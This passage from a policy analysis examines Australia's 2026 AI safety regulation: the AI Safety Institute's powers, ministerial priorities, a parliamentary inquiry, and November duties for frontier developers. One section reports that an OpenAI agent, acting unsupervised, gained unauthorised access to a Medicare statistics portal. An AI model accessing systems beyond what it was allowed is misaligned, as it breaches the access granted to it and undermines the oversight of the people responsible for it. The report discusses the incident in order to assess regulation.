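His comparison with Britain was accurate. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the British science department, and Sadler still recommended it as a model. But independence matters more in Australia, because the department that houses the safety institute also houses the National AI Centre, which turns the institute's findings into guidance for business. Sadler had already pointed out that the centre has a competing interest in AI adoption.

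In its November 2025 brief, the department called the institute a key element of Australia's approach to regulating AI, which depends on someone finding the gaps in existing laws. Conroy's staff are public servants, and a finding that the gaps are too wide to close one at a time would count against their own minister's policy. They may well report it to him anyway, but the public would have no easy way of knowing, because advice to a minister is usually confidential. A separate agency would be one remedy, but a firm commitment to publish test results and reported gaps in the law would solve much of the problem at lower cost.

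### Access to models

Australia's AI Safety Institute has no power to make a company hand over a model before release. It works with frontier companies under voluntary memorandums of understanding, so more money or independence would not let it test a model that the developer refused to share.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's institute has no such power either. It depends on the companies' goodwill, which proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The British regained access after 17 days.

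Kate Chaney MP's website (2026), summarising her case for more money, attributes Britain's early access to models such as Anthropic's Mythos to its much larger funding. The argument has some merit, since developers have more reason to cooperate with testers who find flaws they have missed. But the September episode shows that even the best-funded institute of its kind can lose access because of a decision in Washington. A legal right to test models would put Australia in a stronger position, provided the developer had Australian customers or operations it wanted to keep.

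"Toothless tiger", Shoebridge's phrase, therefore fairly describes the institute, but it is a weak criticism of the institute's design. Chaney herself had said that such an institute should support regulators, not be one. The institute lacked the power to act on its warnings, but that power belonged with a regulator, and the government proposed one in November 2026.

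## The turn to binding rules and the critics' response, July to December 2026

The government began to sound more worried about AI in July 2026, though its policy changed more slowly. Early that month Charlton divided AI safety into two problems: everyday harms that grow as more people use AI, and frontier risks that could create new kinds of harm. He promised to pursue safety "through every relevant agency and regulator", with new powers and tougher enforcement where existing laws needed them, according to independent MP Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), published on her website. Ayres had defended the same approach in December, but Charlton now suggested that the government might soon need new powers.

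Chaney said the government had "really taken a hands-off approach", and thought that leaving the job to every agency had made it slow and passive. She did not necessarily want one comprehensive act. A priority among the 18 recommendations in her discussion paper was the digital duty of care, which the government had promised but not yet delivered. Toby Walsh, who had applauded the AI Safety Institute, said existing laws would not be enough, but that it mattered less whether parliament put the new protections in one act or several. Both had moved away from the question that dominated the previous December. A multi-agency approach could satisfy them if it produced binding duties, including for general-purpose models, which no agency was responsible for.

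### The July announcements

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set out the government's wider strategy in a speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, at the University of Sydney on 15 July. He said AI "is a bigger challenge and a bigger opportunity than social media" (quoted in Matulionyte, 2026, *Australia wants to ‘manage’ AI*). He also argued that no government could pause the technology, and said he was serious about attracting frontier AI investment.

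The Prime Minister announced an Office of AI inside his own department and a set of Australian AI Standards, which were mostly about data centres. Under the plan in *AI in Australia's interests*, the media release accompanying his speech, large data centres would be legally required to underwrite their own new power supply and pay the full cost of connecting to the grid. They would also have to cut their power use when the grid needed it and use water as efficiently as possible. State and territory leaders were to consider the plan in August, and the government expected to legislate early in 2027. The release listed safety among several requirements that the standards would make easier to verify, but it set out no safety duties for the companies that build models.

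A promise of binding rules was real progress for the crossbench senators who had complained in June about voluntary principles for data centres, but green groups still wanted a moratorium on approvals until the rules were in force. Joe Rafalowicz of Greenpeace Australia complained that there were no plans to regulate data centres until at least 2027, SBS reported. The government also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control. The Media Entertainment and Arts Alliance, a union, and the bodies that collect royalties for musicians welcomed that assurance. Some creative groups had feared weaker copyright law after it emerged that Anthropic had lobbied for clarity on copyright alongside a proposed $21.6 billion investment.

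Shoebridge correctly objected that the Office of AI had no statutory powers. A prime minister can create such an office in a day because it lacks those powers. It could coordinate departments and help prepare a bill, but it could not order a company to do anything. That design was reasonable for an office whose stated job was to speed up the standards, although the office would have been a poor substitute for a regulator.

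Ayres's name appeared below the Prime Minister's on the release. In his quoted remarks, he said the standards would "make sure AI investments are on Australia's terms" and strengthen the country's resilience, security and economy. He did not mention duties for developers. Because the new office was placed in the Prime Minister's department, the standards would also be coordinated outside the department Ayres ran.

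On 20 July, a date given in Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), six ministers followed with a joint list of AI safety priorities. Ayres signed it but led none of the five:

| Priority | Lead minister | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Digital duty of care | Anika Wells, Communications | Legislate |
| Privacy | Michelle Rowland, Attorney-General | Consult on a second round of reform |
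| Workplace safety | Amanda Rishworth, Employment and Workplace Relations | Pursue through a forum on AI and employment |
| Consumer protection | Andrew Leigh, Assistant Minister for Productivity and Competition | Examine options on surveillance pricing and AI agents that shop |
| Automated decisions in federal agencies | Michelle Rowland | Develop a framework |

Henry Fraser, a law academic at the Queensland University of Technology who had criticised the plan's safety chapter in March, welcomed the renewed energy. It was less clear that the list amounted to a coherent programme. Only the duty of care came with a commitment to legislate, and the other four items were still being discussed or drafted. None was aimed specifically at frontier developers, although Charlton had described frontier risks as half of the problem less than two weeks earlier. Rowland and colleagues said their list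 was not exhaustive and pointed to the AI Safety Institute's work on frontier models, but the institute could only advise.

### An incident nobody had to report

In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *Australia Proposes AI Regulator With Penalty Powers After OpenAI Portal Access* (2026) dates the breach to 18 June, 16 days after the institute opened. The government learned of it only in September, at least ten weeks later, when OpenAI reported it through a generic inbox.

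The agent in the Medicare incident was acting without supervision but did not compromise personal data, according to The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026), a report by the news agency AAP. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) made the incident sound worse by describing it as a rogue agent hacking a Medicare database. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how much damage such agents can do. It much more strongly suggests that the government had no reliable way of finding out.

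Privacy and critical infrastructure law require the organisation that suffers a breach to report it, so reporting depends on the victim noticing. Neither law puts a general duty on developers to report what their agents have done to others. Unauthorised access to a computer is an offence, so Ayres could still say that existing law applied, but police cannot investigate a breach they have not heard about. The expert survey that Australians for AI Safety publicised ten months before the breach had covered the risk of agents taking unauthorised actions.

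In September, the government commissioned a rapid review of how it handles cyber breaches involving AI. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before a parliamentary committee in October. He said the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model misuses the internet. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Because the company responsible for the breach supported it, mandatory reporting had become the easiest of the critics' demands for the government to accept.

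The Greens wanted a larger change. On 7 September they made Shoebridge their spokesperson on AI as well as digital rights, and he called for a Minister for AI and an AI act. In a release from the Australian Greens (2026), he blamed an "incoherent and slow response" on the government for spreading responsibility across departments and laws. He also wanted AI that Australians owned and controlled, and said the proposed duty of care would fail unless it dealt with chatbots and agents that encourage extremism or risky behaviour.

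Ayres had argued in December that a general AI act would make it unclear who was responsible for what, and that existing regulators should each have a clear job. But six ministers had since signed the July priorities, and nobody had been responsible for receiving a report from OpenAI. This made Shoebridge's complaint about scattered responsibility look stronger. A single minister would have given companies someone to report to, but without a law requiring them to report, they could still have chosen not to.

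### The joint committee and its critics

Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, with Labor MP Jo Briskey as chair and Liberal senator Jonathon Duniam as co-chair. The committee sent Albanese early advice on 12 October. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also recommended that companies give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, and that the government immediately review the protections on its own data.

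The second idea dealt with a weakness in the AI Safety Institute, which can test only the models that companies agree to share. A company that wants Australian land and electricity for training has a reason to accept conditions. Those conditions would not affect companies that train their models elsewhere and only sell them to Australians, and most of the models Australians use today come from such companies.

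Pocock, who had seen the letter before its release, was more concerned about how the committee had produced it. He said that an adviser in the Prime Minister's office had vetted the recommendations in advance, and that he feared the committee was serving "a political purpose" instead of scrutinising policy. According to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026), AAP saw a marked-up copy in which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages. Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was working independently. The copy shows that the Prime Minister's office commented on the letter before he officially received it, which is awkward for an independent inquiry, but it does not show that the office made the committee soften anything.

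Others thought the committee was too gentle with the companies. Walsh wrote in *The Guardian* on 7 October that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. Brookes (2026) reported in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* that when Walsh appeared two weeks later, Duniam demanded to know why he had not supplied the questions. The campaign group GetUp hosted a petition that described the inquiry as dominated by Labor and the Coalition. An opinion piece from the Australia Institute, a think tank, asked in its title whether the hearings were scrutiny or "a corporate sales pitch" (The Point's *AI Select Committee*). These complaints concern the committee's manner more than its advice, which went further than anything the government had then proposed for frontier developers.

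### The November package

On 10 November Albanese announced that the government would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies and set up a regulator to enforce them. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) linked the announcement to worldwide unease after a string of hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The duties would form part of the Australian AI Standards, which until then had dealt mainly with data centres.

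There were to be six duties, for companies seeking to operate in Australia. They included requirements to:

- assess the risks of their systems;
- maintain security controls through every stage of development and deployment;
- let independent third parties evaluate their models;
- keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks, meaning the documents that set out how a company manages such risks;
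- notify the government rapidly of incidents.

This account combines White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* and Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The regulator would be able to impose significant penalties on companies that did not comply.

Albanese also released the rapid review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. One was that the government consider making AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, which means a system acting against its developer's intentions. Another was that it consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules. Accepting these recommendations committed the government only to considering the measures. Albanese's announcement of duties settled whether companies would have to report incidents, but criminal penalties remained a possibility.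 Making it an offence to fail to meet a safety duty could help prosecutors because, depending on how parliament wrote the offence, they could charge a company for its own failure without proving that anyone intended an agent to break in.

The table compares the package with what critics had asked for.

| Demand | Made by | November package |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers before harm occurs | Australians for AI Safety; the 2024 guardrails proposal | Yes, for frontier companies |
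| Tests before a model's release | Good Ancestors; the 2024 guardrails proposal | Independent evaluation, with its timing and consequences still to be settled |
| Published safety frameworks and test results | Good Ancestors | Continuing disclosure of frameworks |
| Reports of failures and near misses | Good Ancestors | Mandatory for incidents; near misses depend on how the law treats misaligned behaviour |
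| A regulator for AI | Shoebridge; the 2024 Senate committee | Yes, for frontier companies |
| An AI act covering the whole economy | Shoebridge; the 2024 Senate committee; Australians for AI Safety | No |
| Checks on AI that decides loans and welfare payments | Shoebridge | Outside the duties; a separate framework would cover federal agencies but not banks |
| Early access to models for security agencies | The joint committee | Not guaranteed by a general duty to allow independent evaluation |

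The package comes closest to the demands of Sadler's campaign. It would put duties on the developer and require more on incident reporting than the voluntary start that Good Ancestors had been willing to accept in April. It offers much less to Shoebridge, whose examples usually involve a bank or a government department using ordinary AI. A lender could use an unfair model without any frontier company breaching the new duties.

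The government appears to have changed its mind because of the June incident rather than the campaign. White describes the package as a response to the incident, and the review that Albanese accepted was about it. The campaigners had asked for similar measures beforehand, but so had Ayres's own department in 2024. There is also little reason to credit Ayres with the change, since the Prime Minister announced both the July standards and the November duties.

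### Penalties, thresholds and dates

Albanese did not say how large the penalties would be. Olivia Shen, an expert on national security and AI, told AAP that the digital duty of care might be a guide. That bill, then before parliament, would fine social media companies up to $109.2 million for failing to protect users from harmful content. A lower maximum for AI companies would look like "a slap on the wrist", she said, while a much higher one might discourage investment. She also noted that companies could leave a small market like Australia more easily than a large one.

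A fixed maximum fine of $109.2 million would be a weak deterrent for the biggest developers. The European Union's data protection law allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's global revenue. At that rate, any company with revenue above about $2.7 billion could face a larger fine, and the leading AI companies earn far more. Labor had already declined to impose revenue-based fines on social media companies. If parliament gave the regulator the power to keep unsafe models off the Australian market, that power would probably matter more than the fine to a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

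The threshold is harder to get right. The government defines frontier companies as the developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Because this test is relative, a company some months behind the leaders may fall outside it while releasing a model as capable as the one that entered the Medicare portal. The risk is greater if anyone can download that model, because users can remove its safeguards. A threshold based on what a model can do would match the risk better than one based on how its developer ranks, but regulators would need to test more models.

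EconoTimes reported on the day of the announcement that the government had set no date for introducing the legislation. In July, before it added the duties for frontier companies, the government had expected to legislate the AI Standards early in 2027. Albanese also did not say whether the new law would have penalised OpenAI for its breach or its slow disclosure.

### The final report and Pocock's dissent

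The joint committee published its final report later in November, making more than 40 recommendations. It backed an AI safety regulator, noting that the Prime Minister had already announced one, and called for a new parliamentary committee to monitor AI. It also proposed a way for creators to be paid when companies train models on their work, with penalties for companies that did not comply, and earlier consultation with workers before employers introduce AI. None of the recommendations was yet law, as Dynamic Business noted in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

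The committee wanted Australia to host the training of frontier models, subject to conditions. According to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*, the plans include national standards on energy and water and some computing capacity reserved for domestic use.

Pocock responded with a 69-page dissenting report. He said the committee had been silent or too weak on several issues of fundamental concern to the public, and that the major parties were putting foreign AI companies ahead of Australians. He called for a 5 per cent levy on data centre revenue and a pause on all approvals until stringent rules were in place. Those rules would ban gas as a primary power source, limit diesel generators and apply to data centres already built or under construction. He opposed any change to copyright law without full public consultation and the consent of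 most rights holders. "Australia must not become the copyright equivalent of the Cayman Islands," he said, as quoted in CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper.

He also doubted the "leverage" that supporters of frontier training expected Australia to gain. Their case has some force, because a developer with an expensive data centre in New South Wales cannot ignore an Australian regulator as easily as one with only a website. But the government would also have something to lose, because it was counting on AI investment to raise productivity, and Shen had already warned that severe penalties might drive that investment away. A regulator that could act without approval from the ministers seeking the investment could use this leverage more easily, but in November the government had not yet explained how independent its regulator would be.
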